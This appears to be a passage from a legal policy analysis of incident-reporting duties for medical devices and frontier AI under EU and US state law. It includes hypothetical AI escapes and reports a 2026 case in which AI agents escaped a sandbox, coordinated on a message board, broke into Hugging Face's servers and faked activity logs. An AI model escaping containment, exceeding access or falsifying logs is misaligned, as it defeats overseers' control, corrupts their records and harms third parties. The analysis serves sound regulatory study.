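Medical device law places more of the reporting burden on companies. In the United States, Part 803 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires manufacturers to report to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. They must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if its recurrence, in that device or a similar one they sell, would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury.

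The manufacturer has to assume that the malfunction will happen again. The word "likely" applies to the harm that would follow, so even a rare fault may have to be reported. Suppose a fault occurs once in a million uses and kills the patient in half of those cases. The chance that any particular use will kill someone is only one in two million, but the manufacturer would still have to report the fault, because if it recurred, the chance of a death would be 50 per cent.

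Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, the term "incident" includes malfunctions, deterioration in a device's performance, user errors caused by the device's design, and inadequate instructions. An incident is serious if it "led, might have led or might lead" to a death, a serious deterioration in someone's health or a serious threat to public health. The first draft of the AI Act used almost the same words, but legislators later shortened them to "leads to".

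The two EU laws therefore treat the same near miss differently. If an AI system that is itself a medical device misses a tumour and a radiologist catches the mistake in time, the manufacturer may have to report it under the device regulation, but it would not meet the AI Act's definition of a serious incident.

### A faulty infusion pump under both laws

An infusion pump delivers a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. Suppose a nurse sets one to give morphine at 5 millilitres an hour, but a faulty key registers one press as two, and the pump starts at 55. She notices the wrong rate on the screen a few seconds later and stops the pump. The patient is unharmed, and the hospital tells the manufacturer.

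Under the American rule, the pump has malfunctioned because it did not perform as intended. The manufacturer must then consider what could happen if the key stuck again. The nurse might already have left the room, and a patient who receives eleven times the intended dose of morphine may stop breathing. The malfunction is therefore reportable, even though the nurse caught the error this time and even if the company had sold 50,000 pumps without a complaint.

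The fault is also a serious incident in the EU. It might have led to this patient's death, and it might lead to another's.

American and European law could require different things if the pump contained saline. Most patients would tolerate an extra 50 millilitres an hour for some time, but a few with severe heart failure might become dangerously ill. An American manufacturer could argue that it need not report the malfunction because a recurrence would not be likely to cause serious injury. A European manufacturer would find it harder to justify not reporting, because "might lead" is a weaker standard.

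| | United States, Part 803 | EU Medical Device Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Event required | Malfunction | Incident, which includes malfunctions, some user errors and inadequate instructions |
| Test when nobody is hurt | Death or serious injury likely if the malfunction recurred | Event might have led or might lead to a listed harm |
| Morphine at 55 instead of 5 | Reportable | Reportable |
| Saline at 55 instead of 5 | Probably not reportable | Probably reportable |
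| Usual deadline for the manufacturer | 30 calendar days | 15 days |
| Manufacturer unsure whether to report | May decide not to if a qualified person reasonably concludes that serious harm is unlikely | Must report within the deadline |

American manufacturers must also keep a record of how they decided whether to report each event, including their reasons for not reporting. An FDA inspector can read why a company thought the saline case was harmless. The AI laws in New York and Illinois have no equivalent requirement.

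In its guidance, the FDA presumes that a malfunction that has already caused a death or serious injury is "likely" to do so again. The presumption generally lasts until two years have passed without further deaths or serious injuries, unless the manufacturer has data showing that the chance of another is remote.

### Reports that never arrive

The FDA receives more than two million device reports a year, but many problems may still go unreported. In 1986 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, estimated that fewer than 1 per cent of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA. At the time only manufacturers and importers had to report. Congress extended the duty to hospitals in 1990, but only for deaths and serious injuries.

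The hospital with the faulty morphine pump therefore has no federal duty to tell anyone. If the nurse fetches another pump, the manufacturer may never learn about the malfunction. AI laws that put the whole reporting duty on developers have the same weakness.

An authority can also receive reports without sharing them with the people who could use them. In 2019 Kaiser Health News revealed that the FDA had allowed some manufacturers to send summaries of incidents to a database the public could not search. The agency had received more than a million such reports since 2016, including thousands about malfunctions of surgical staplers. Doctors who checked the public database before choosing a stapler would have seen only a small fraction of the known problems. The FDA ended the programme that year and published the records.

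### What AI law could borrow

The recurrence test would resolve part of the disagreement over the failed network filter. Under a test modelled on Part 803, both developers would assume that the filter and the alarm failed together again and consider what a model was likely to do with the open connection. They would need no baseline, and the repair would be irrelevant. They might still disagree about whether the model was capable of serious harm, but they could investigate that narrower question with tests.

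The reference to "similar" devices would also be useful. One of the two developers planned to put a more capable model behind the same filter, and a manufacturer in that position has to consider its other products as well as the one that failed. (Part 803 covers only devices already on the market, so an AI law would have to extend the idea to models still in development.)

Annex 13's approach suits cases in which an AI system gets past several controls. Under the AAIA's method, the website assistant's entry into the hospital's server would be a serious incident, because only a technician's chance discovery prevented harm. When the assistant had only left its practice network and reached another of the developer's computers, a firewall, a monitoring system and a human reviewer might still have stopped it before it reached any hospital. An authority could require an urgent report of the entry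 into the hospital's server and a routine report of the exit from the practice network.

The confidentiality that ASRS offers pilots would be harder to provide for AI engineers. A pilot who reports to ASRS is hard to identify among the tens of thousands who fly the same types of aircraft. Only a few companies develop the most capable models, and perhaps a dozen people at one of them know about a given test. If a report describes the model in enough detail to be useful, the employer can probably guess who wrote it. Engineers who report would therefore need legal protection against retaliation as well as having their names removed.

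Immunity is also simpler to offer to individuals than to companies. A pilot gains little from misreading an instruction, but a developer that skips a safety test may gain several weeks on its competitors, so a promise not to punish it could reward the shortcut. Excluding deliberate violations, as the FAA does, would help, but investigators would have to work out whether anyone at a large company had made a deliberate choice.

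### When nobody knows what the accident would look like

Investigators of aviation and medical device incidents can judge a near miss because they know the accident it resembles. Everyone who heard about the United crew that flew low over a mountain in October 1974 knew that the plane would have crashed if it had been a little lower. Similarly, doctors know that too much morphine can slow or stop a patient's breathing.

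Some dangerous AI capabilities also have clear precedents. Human criminals have broken into hospitals' computers, so an authority can predict reasonably well what an AI system might do there, and chemists know what nerve agents do. For capabilities like these, the AAIA's method and the recurrence test should work about as well as they do for aircraft and pumps.

Other capabilities may not resemble anything that investigators have seen. Suppose a model that answers messages for a bank becomes able to coordinate thousands of separate conversations, and could persuade many customers to withdraw their money on the same morning. Bank runs are familiar, but one started by a bank's own assistant in private conversations would be new. Nobody could predict with much confidence how many customers it would persuade, whether other banks' assistants would respond, or which existing safeguards would still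 work. An investigator would need to know what the defences had to stop before counting how many remained.

The recurrence test also requires a malfunction, and there may not have been one. The bank's model has become better at conversation. If an engineer discovers the new ability by reading transcripts in which every customer got a helpful answer, she has found no fault to apply the test to.

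## Duties to report a danger when there has been no incident

Even if the bank's engineer has no incident to report, an authority might still learn of the danger through other disclosures that companies must make. The EU and California require these when a product presents a risk, when a developer's safety argument no longer holds, when a developer releases a changed model, or on a set date. California also protects some employees who disclose a danger themselves. All of these rules can apply even if nobody has been harmed.

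### High-risk systems that present a risk

Under Article 20 of the AI Act, a provider with reason to think that a high-risk system it has released breaches the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. The provider must also tell its distributors and, where applicable, the deployers. It need not tell an authority unless the system "presents a risk". Once the provider becomes aware of such a risk, the European Commission's *Article 20* requires it to immediately investigate the causes and inform the market surveillance authority and any body that certified the system. The investigation must involve any deployer that reported the problem, so the duty covers systems already in use.

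The meaning of "presents a risk" comes from the EU's general regulation on market surveillance, which defines risk as the combination of the probability that a hazard will cause harm and the severity of that harm (EUR-Lex, 2024). A product presents a risk if it could harm health, safety or other listed interests more than is reasonable and acceptable in normal or reasonably foreseeable use, even if no incident has occurred. Article 79(1) of the AI Act adopts this definition, but only for risks to health, safety or fundamental rights (European Commission, *Article 79*). A system that might poison a river without endangering anybody would probably not qualify, although serious harm to the environment is a serious incident once it has happened.

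Article 20 partly fills the gap that Article 73 leaves for near misses. In the earlier lift example, the provider had no serious incident to report because a worker stopped the lift in time. But the faulty component could plainly kill someone, so Article 20 would probably require a report after the first case.

Some near misses reveal no new danger. Suppose a scan-reading system misses 2 per cent of tumours, as documented, and doctors check every result. If a radiologist catches one more missed tumour, the provider learns nothing new about the system and probably has nothing to report.

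A provider must correct a breach that it has "reason to consider" exists, but it must report a risk only once it "becomes aware" of that risk. A company with unread, alarming complaints may have reason to suspect a breach, yet it could argue that it was not aware of a risk.

The provider must also describe "the nature of the non-compliance", which seems to imply that a dangerous system always breaks a rule. But a system might gain a capability that nobody tested for and still meet every requirement. Article 82 of the Act covers this possibility. According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 82*, an authority that finds a compliant high-risk system dangerous will require the operator to reduce the risk. It would be odd if the provider didn't have to report the same danger, and the words "in particular" before the list of contents suggest that a report can cover other matters.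 A provider that preferred not to report could still argue that the duty applies only to non-compliant systems.

Once an authority has sufficient reason to think that a system presents a risk, Article 79 requires it to evaluate the system. If the system does not comply with the Act, the authority must order the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days, or sooner where other EU product law requires it. A report under Article 20 can therefore lead to a recall before anyone is injured.

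The website assistant is probably not a high-risk system, so Article 20 would not apply to it. Article 79 refers to AI systems in general, so an authority could still evaluate the assistant if the authority somehow learned of the danger. But it would be checking compliance with an Act that imposes few requirements on systems that are not high-risk, and Article 82 covers only high-risk ones.

The two articles also start to apply at different times. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79* gives 2 August 2026 as the date for the authorities' powers. The Omnibus postponed the part of the Act that contains Article 20 (amended *Article 113*), and the same site's *Article 20* gives 2 December 2027 as the earliest date it will bind any provider. For at least 16 months, then, authorities can act on a danger but providers have no duty under Article 20 to tell them about it.

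### A safety justification that no longer holds

When signatories to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice release one of the most capable general-purpose models, they also send the AI Office a Model Report. The report must explain why the developer considers the model's systemic risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would make them unacceptable. Commitment 7 of the Safety and Security chapter requires the developer to update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this justification.

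The Code gives examples of such grounds. The model's capabilities may have changed materially through further training, access to new tools or more computing power when it runs. Companies may have started building it into different kinds of system. A serious incident or near miss may have involved the model or one like it, or new research may have cast doubt on the original tests. No other duty in this section expressly treats a change in capabilities as a reason to tell an authority. The Code also counts near misses as grounds, although Article 3(49) leaves them out.

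Memory is not among the examples, but the list is open, so a material gain in capability through memory could also count.

If the developer plans the change, it must finish the update before the change reaches the market. Otherwise, it must finish the update within a reasonable time after it learns of the grounds for it. Signatories must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model's capabilities have not changed.

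Whether a discovery requires an update depends partly on what the developer wrote in its original report. Suppose the developer of the model behind the website assistant had argued that the risk was acceptable because the model could not break into realistic networks. The break-in on the practice machine would undermine that argument, and the developer should update the AI Office. If the developer had instead accepted that the model might be good at hacking and relied on monitoring to stop it, the developer could say that the same break-in did not weaken its argument. That position is somewhat reasonable, since the AI Office would already know about the danger.

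Developers that have not signed the Code are not bound by this duty. They must still assess and reduce systemic risks under Article 55, but they can show compliance in other ways. A signatory can also miss a capability that a customer's own tools have given the model if the signatory has no reason to suspect a change.

### Quarterly summaries of risk from internal use

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" they make of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own frontier models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates to the Office in writing. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*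 (2026), so the first summaries on the three-month schedule were presumably due around April.

The summaries are due on a set date, so a developer does not have to decide whether anything has gone wrong. They also cover models that nobody outside the company can use yet, which is valuable because a developer may use a new model for its own research for months before any customer sees it.

This duty applies to a released model only as far as the developer itself uses it. If the website assistant's developer also runs the assistant on its own servers, the summary covers the risk from that use but not from customers' use. The Act does not define internal use, so it is unclear whether a safety test counts.

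The word "any" creates a further gap, because the Act requires a summary of whatever assessments exist but sets no minimum number. A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it assesses risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets round its oversight, and it can face a civil penalty if it does not follow that framework. But the developer writes the framework, and if it promised only one assessment a year, it might have nothing to summarise in three quarters out of four.

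It is also unclear what the Office must do with the summaries. Under the text that AGORA reproduces, the Office must review developers' incident reports and may pass them on to other parts of government, but neither provision mentions the summaries. The Office must restrict access to the summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and its annual report covers only incidents. So a summary could describe a serious danger, and nobody would have an express duty to read it.

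### When a changed model needs a new report

SB 53 also requires frontier developers to publish a transparency report on their websites before or when they deploy a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". Deploying a model means making it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. The report is public, so authorities can read it too.

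Every frontier developer must include basic facts in its report, such as the languages the model supports and its intended uses. Only large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. A smaller developer could therefore comply without disclosing a dangerous capability. Developers may also redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must explain the redactions in general terms and keep the redacted information for five years, but the Act does not require them to send it to the Office.

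The Act does not define "substantially modified". Large developers must describe in their frameworks how they decide what qualifies. Smaller developers do not need a framework, so they do not have to write down any test.

Continual training, in which a model keeps learning from new data after release, probably counts as modification. The Act's definition of a frontier model refers to "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications", and the word "other" implies that these two kinds of training are themselves material modifications. (The passage is about how much computing power to count, so it is only a clue.)

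It is harder to say whether any one update is substantial. Suppose a framework treats a gain of 10 percentage points on a hacking test as substantial, and daily training raises the model's score by 0.2 points. No daily update is substantial by that standard, but after 100 days the score has risen by 20 points. If the developer compared each version with the one in its last transparency report, it would owe a new report after 50 days, but the Act does not require that comparison.

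Memory fits the wording less well. The Act defines model weights as numbers that training adjusts, which doesn't include an assistant's notes. A developer could argue that adding memory changed the product around the model but not the model itself. Launching a memory function might still count, since customers get something different on a known date, and a cautious developer could write this into its framework. But if the assistant then spends six months collecting methods and passwords, the developer deploys nothing new in that time, so no report would fall due.

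The same difficulty arises when a dangerous capability was present at release but discovered later. If a user finds in July that a model released in March can help design a pathogen, the developer does not have to replace the March report until it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The Act prohibits a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk, and leaving the old report online might eventually amount to one. But this prohibition would compel disclosure only indirectly, and the Act excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

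### Employees who disclose a danger

SB 53 bars a frontier developer from preventing or punishing certain disclosures by a "covered employee" to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the Act's transparency rules, or that its activities create a "specific and substantial danger" to the public because of a catastrophic risk.

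Employees can disclose a danger even if the developer does not agree that there has been an incident. The disclosure can concern a test result or a failed control in a released or unreleased model. But employees do not have to disclose anything, so the authority learns of the danger only if one of them is willing to risk their career by reporting it.

The Act reduces that risk by letting an employee sue over retaliation, whereas only the Attorney General can enforce the developer's reporting duties. If she shows that her disclosure contributed to her dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

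These protections cover few people, because a covered employee must be "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". An engineer on the safety team would qualify, but one who maintains the website assistant's billing code and finds evidence of a danger in a log file by accident probably would not. California's general whistleblower law still protects her if she reports a violation of the law, but a dangerous capability may not violate any law. Outside testers who are not employees do not seem to qualify as covered employees either. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the narrow eligibility to late amendments, which also weakened safeguards that critics had sought.

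The danger must also involve a catastrophic risk as the Act defines one, so the ability to break into a single hospital might not be enough. The employee provisions define a critical safety incident separately, and their definition includes the theft of model weights that leads only to property damage. This definition affects who counts as a covered employee but does not expand what developers must report.

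### Reports due on a date and reports due after an event

An employee can make a disclosure at any time. The companies' duties depend on an event, a date or, under the Code, both.

| Duty | What makes a report due | Recipient | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 20 | Provider becomes aware of a risk | Market surveillance authority and any certifying body | Immediately |
| Code of Practice, Model Report update | Safety justification materially undermined, or six months have passed | AI Office | Before a planned change reaches the market; otherwise within a reasonable time |
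| SB 53, internal-use summary | A date | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule |
| SB 53, transparency report | Deployment of a new or substantially modified model | The public | Before or at deployment |

Periodic reports are slower than reports of critical safety incidents, for which SB 53 sets much shorter deadlines. If a developer is equally likely to assess a new danger on any day of a quarter, the Office of Emergency Services will wait about 45 days on average for the summary, and up to three months. That is too long if someone has stolen a model's weights or an assistant is inside a hospital's network.

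An authority can tell when a periodic report is missing. If the Office expects a summary on 1 July and none arrives, it can call the developer the next day. But when no incident report arrives, the Office cannot tell whether nothing happened, nobody noticed, or a lawyer decided that the event did not qualify.

Periodic reports also provide the baseline needed to test whether risk has "increased". Suppose a developer reports in its March summary that a model failed in all 50 attempts to enter a realistic hospital network, and in its June summary that it succeeded in 12 of 50. Anyone who reads both can see the change, even if the developer calls the risk acceptable each time. Periodic reports suit a capability that grows through memory or daily training, because there may be no single event to report. The workload is also predictable, since ten large developers on the standard schedule would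 send 40 summaries a year.

Periodic reports can become routine. If a developer sends much the same paragraph every quarter, the official reading it may miss a change. When an event triggers the report, the recipient at least knows that something is different. The Code's combination of the two seems better than either alone, provided that developers keep testing models after release. They can only report capabilities that someone has found.

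California may strengthen both kinds of reporting. In *Trust but Verify*, a report on implementing SB 53, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) conclude that the state will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Eight days after its publication, the state released its own recommendations, which the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises. They would expand incident reporting and require independent safety testing at every stage of training, development and deployment. Tests during deployment could find a capability that a released model had acquired since its last transparency report. The recommendations do not bind developers unless they become law.

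## The 2026 Hugging Face intrusion as a test of the definitions

California wrote its recommendations after AI agents run by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into another company's servers in July 2026. (An agent is an AI system that works towards a goal over many steps without a person approving each one.) The case is a good test of the definitions because it alarmed governments but injured nobody.

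### What the agents did

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that the agents in this test ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity and confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated environment with no internet access.

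The agents got out through a previously unknown software flaw. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, to get information that would help them in the test. As the broadcaster KQED put it, OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to break into another company's servers.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July.

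In August OpenAI published a report on the attack. It also gave limited access to two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, which published their own findings. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, about 1,200 agents found a message board that agents were using to communicate, and 700 of them joined the attack. METR also found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs.

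The outside investigation covered only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well the company had handled the incident.

Nobody died or was injured. Arnold and Llerena describe the financial harm as limited, but point out that the agents placed a real burden on a company that had nothing to do with the test. Hugging Face had to remove an intruder from its systems.

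### The state's reading of SB 53

On 10 August a California legislative committee held a hearing on the attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports under SB 53, told the committee that the event "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A spokesperson for the Office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

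The spokesperson is right about the purpose of the Act, but the statement doesn't explain why this incident fell outside it. A thief breaking into an AI company's payroll system would also be a cybersecurity incident involving an AI company, and there would be no reason to report it under an AI safety law. The Hugging Face intrusion differs because the company's own models carried it out.

The state's conclusion is clearly correct for three of SB 53's four limbs. The limbs on model weights and loss of control both require death or bodily injury, and no one was hurt. The limb on model weights would therefore not apply even if the agents had copied a frontier model's weights. The limb on loss of control does not apply even though the agents had plainly gone beyond the limits OpenAI set.

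The limb on catastrophic risk is nearly as clear. The conduct fits, since the agents carried out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. But the Act describes a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, and nothing close to that happened.

### Whether the agents deceived OpenAI

The fourth limb, on deception of the developer, is open to argument. Arnold and Llerena considered it in July, before METR's report, and thought the agents might have used deceptive techniques or might simply have used every available means to solve the task. The public did not yet know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

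METR's finding about the logs supplies part of that missing fact. Leaving the sandbox through a software flaw defeats a control without deceiving anyone, but a false log can mislead the people who rely on it, who in this case worked for OpenAI. Mission Local's account leaves open the possibility that the agents changed the logs for a reason unrelated to monitoring.

SB 53's exception for evaluations probably does not apply to OpenAI's test. The Act excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour, although Mission Local describes it as covering incidents that happen outside an evaluation. OpenAI's test measured the ability to carry out cyberattacks, so Arnold and Llerena consider the incident arguably outside the exception.

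They regard the last condition, that the behaviour demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk", as the hardest to satisfy. They argue that most improvements in a model's capabilities raise the potential consequences of its actions, and that an attack that injured nobody and cost little falls far short of mass casualties.

The second part of their argument seems weaker than the first. The condition concerns the risk that the behaviour reveals, which can be large even when the damage is small. Hundreds of agents joined an attack that no human had directed, and OpenAI did not know that its agents were responsible until after Hugging Face had stopped them. But OpenAI had deliberately turned off some safeguards, and an attacker would need several more steps to get from one company's servers to $1 billion in damage. Careful lawyers could disagree about whether the behaviour met the condition,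 and the Office's view would not bind a court.

Evidence of deception may also arrive after a report is due. OpenAI had discovered its part in the attack by 21 July. If that discovery started SB 53's 15-day period, any report was due by 5 August, about three weeks before METR published its findings. OpenAI could presumably read its own logs sooner, but a developer may need a long investigation to establish deception. Arnold and Llerena argue that a law should not require developers to have this kind of information before they report, because incident reports are supposed to produce it.

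Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

### The same facts under European law

The intrusion would count as an "incident or malfunctioning" under Article 3(49) of the EU's AI Act, because the agents behaved in a way OpenAI did not intend. But it probably led to none of the four listed outcomes. There was no death or serious harm to health, no irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and no sign of serious damage to property or the environment.

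The outcome most open to dispute is a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The agents might have caused such a breach if they read personal data on Hugging Face's servers. However, they seem to have been looking for information about the test, and the European Commission's draft guidance for high-risk systems would limit reports to large-scale interference.

OpenAI could also argue that the Act did not apply to part of the event. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market, and one of the two models was unreleased.

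The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fits better, because Commitment 9 covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, even if nobody is injured. A signatory could question whether the commitment covers an attack by its model on someone else's computers, or only attacks on the model and the systems that run it. Lecher reports in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* that the agents also compromised OpenAI's own systems, so the distinction might not matter here.

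### The laws that looked for increased risk

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, told Mission Local he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He had an interest in saying so, because the Governor had vetoed that bill and Wiener was running for Congress partly on his AI safety record. He referred to "multiple state pathways" but did not say which language in the bill would have applied.

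His claim is still plausible. SB 1047 listed autonomous behaviour that no user had requested and the critical failure of technical controls, and the intrusion involved both. The harder requirement was that the incident "demonstrably increases the risk" of critical harm. Agents that can attack computers are more dangerous with internet access, so the risk was higher at least while they had it. OpenAI could have replied that the flaw in the sandbox already existed and that the danger fell once the company repaired it, but neither point rules out a higher risk during the intrusion.

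The 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act, repealed before the attack, would have fitted better because it required only "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk". OpenAI presumably expected the sandbox to hold, so the escape was good evidence that it had underestimated the danger, and it could have used the logs to show this to others. It could still have argued that a test with the filters off was weak evidence about the risk of a disaster that killed 100 people.

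New York's current definition and the one in Illinois's SB 315 use the same four categories as California's, so they lead to the same answer. Neither state's duty to report had taken effect in July 2026.

The OECD's definition of a hazard easily covers the intrusion, since the agents' conduct could plausibly have led to much worse harm. The intrusion was probably also an AI incident, because the OECD counts financial loss and damage to an organisation's reputation as harm to property, and Hugging Face bore at least some cost.

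| Definition | Position in July 2026 | Does the intrusion qualify? | How firm is the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, weights and loss of control | In force | No, because nobody was injured | Settled |
| SB 53, catastrophic risk | In force | No, because the harm was far too small | Close to settled |
| SB 53, deception of the developer | In force | No, according to the state | Arguable |
| AI Act, Article 3(49) | In force for the most capable general-purpose models | Probably not | Arguable, especially if the agents reached personal data |
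| EU Code of Practice, Commitment 9 | Voluntary | Probably | Arguable |
| SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Probably | Arguable |
| RAISE Act of 2025 | Repealed | Probably | Arguable, but a stronger case than under SB 1047 |
| RAISE Act from 2027 and Illinois SB 315 | Not yet in effect | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| OECD hazard | Not a legal duty | Yes | Settled |

### Which harms count

Hugging Face suffered harm from the intrusion, so the event was only partly a near miss that a harm-based law failed to cover. If someone breaks into an office and reads the files, most people would say the owner has been wronged even if the burglar takes nothing. The intrusion fell outside SB 53 partly because the law requires harm and partly because it lists so few kinds of harm.

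An earlier draft of SB 53 shows how much the list of harms matters. In the 8 July 2025 version, the limb on loss of control was as harm-based as it is now, but it included damage to rights in money or property, with no minimum amount. Hugging Face's costs might have been enough under that wording.

To cover the July intrusion into Hugging Face, a legislature could therefore either make every loss of control reportable, whether or not harm followed, or keep the harm requirement and add unauthorised entry into another organisation's computers to the list of harms. The two changes would give different results if the facts were slightly different.

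| Variation on the case | Any loss of control is reportable | Harm is required, but the list includes unauthorised entry |
|---|---|---|
| The agents leave the sandbox and only read public websites | Reportable | Not reportable |
| The agents attack Hugging Face, but its defences keep them out | Reportable | Not reportable |
| The agents enter Hugging Face's servers, as they did in July | Reportable | Reportable |
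| A criminal tells a released model to break into Hugging Face, and it succeeds | Probably not reportable | Reportable |

The second row shows the problem with a harm-based law. The agents would be just as capable and OpenAI's controls would have failed in the same way, but OpenAI would have nothing to report because another company had good security.

The last row shows a gap in the other approach. If a model does what its user asks, nobody has clearly lost control of it, even though the victim is no better off. If the developer's rules forbid the request, though, one could argue that the model has escaped the developer's limits. A law could use both triggers.

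### How much a report would have told the state

Even if SB 53 had required OpenAI to report, the Office might have learned little. The Act requires only a few basic facts, and OpenAI's public statement of 21 July already contained about as much information.

Arnold and Llerena write that, to judge the danger, an authority would need to know how hard the sandbox was to escape, what instructions and incentives the agents had, how their safeguards differed from those of the public product, how long the breach lasted before OpenAI noticed, and whether there had been similar incidents before. The outside researchers could not answer all of these questions because they had agreed not to examine some of them.

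The question about earlier incidents may be the most important. If the irregular activity in May was a smaller version of what happened in July, a duty to report failed controls could have given the state a warning before the attack. Mission Local does not describe the activity in enough detail to show whether it was. A harm-based duty would not have produced a warning, because no listed harm occurred in May or July.

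A developer-only duty has another weakness here, because Hugging Face knew about the intrusion first. It could have reported an attack by an unidentified AI agent to the Office, but the Office would not have had to review the report.

### OpenAI's proposal to amend SB 53

On 21 August, OpenAI's global affairs team published a post asking California to strengthen SB 53. Its main request, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, was to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents, meaning "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development, to stop models from getting around a company's internal controls.

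This language closely fits the Hugging Face case. It covers an attack on an outside company, it includes models still in development, and the word "could" means that harm need not have occurred. But the quoted passage describes only a duty to monitor. If California added only those words, a developer would have to look for this conduct but would not have to report it.

Monitoring would still help, because a company cannot report what it has not noticed. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, OpenAI admitted after the attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers thought important. A monitoring duty and a broader reporting trigger would each make the other more useful.

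News reports disagree about how much of a reversal the proposal was. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, says that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, writes that the company lobbied against it. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados tras el incidente* instead calls the new position a change of emphasis, noting that in its August 2025 letter to the Governor, OpenAI asked for state rules to match federal and international ones but did not mention SB 53.

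OpenAI may also gain from stricter rules. It has written that its new safeguards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, a chief executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, suggested that large companies could absorb such costs more easily than their competitors. A monitoring duty may still be a good idea, but its effect on smaller developers needs careful study.

### The Governor's order and the recommendations

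Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order on 18 September. It gave two state agencies until 16 November to recommend changes to the law, including ways to make companies report "a range of loss-of-control incidents" (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). One proposal under consideration would update the definition of a critical safety incident to include events such as the Hugging Face attack, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*.

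SB 53 already mentions loss of control, but only on the condition that someone has died or been injured. An amendment would have to remove or loosen that condition. It would also have to define loss of control, which the Act does not do. Otherwise a developer could argue that it never lost control of an agent it shut down an hour later.

California published its plan on 18 November. The agency that wrote it consulted the Office of Emergency Services, whose official had told legislators in August that the attack was not reportable. The governor's announcement describes the relevant proposal only as an expansion of "safety incident reporting". The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026) reports that the plan would extend disclosure rules to loss-of-control scenarios, with the Hugging Face attack as its example.

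These descriptions make it fairly clear that the authors want incidents like the Hugging Face intrusion to be reportable. They do not establish whether an agent would have to reach an outside company or leaving a sandbox would be enough. That will determine whether California gets a hazard-based trigger or only a longer list of harms.

The plan would also shorten the reporting deadline for critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Arnold and Llerena would instead keep rapid reports for a few of the most severe events and allow more time for incidents like the one at Hugging Face, so that engineers can concentrate on containing the problem. They suggest that a developer could first send a simple notice and then a full report. A 48-hour deadline seems workable if it applies only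 to that notice, but it would be too short for deciding whether an agent had been deceptive.

Another recommendation would extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. This could matter for events like the July attack, since outside testers sometimes see failures the developer would prefer not to disclose.

None of this is law yet. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra pledged to move quickly on legislation after he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

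### A federal definition of a control incident

On 16 October, three federal agencies led by the standards body NIST published voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes the document, which uses "SI" (super intelligence) where most people would write "AI".

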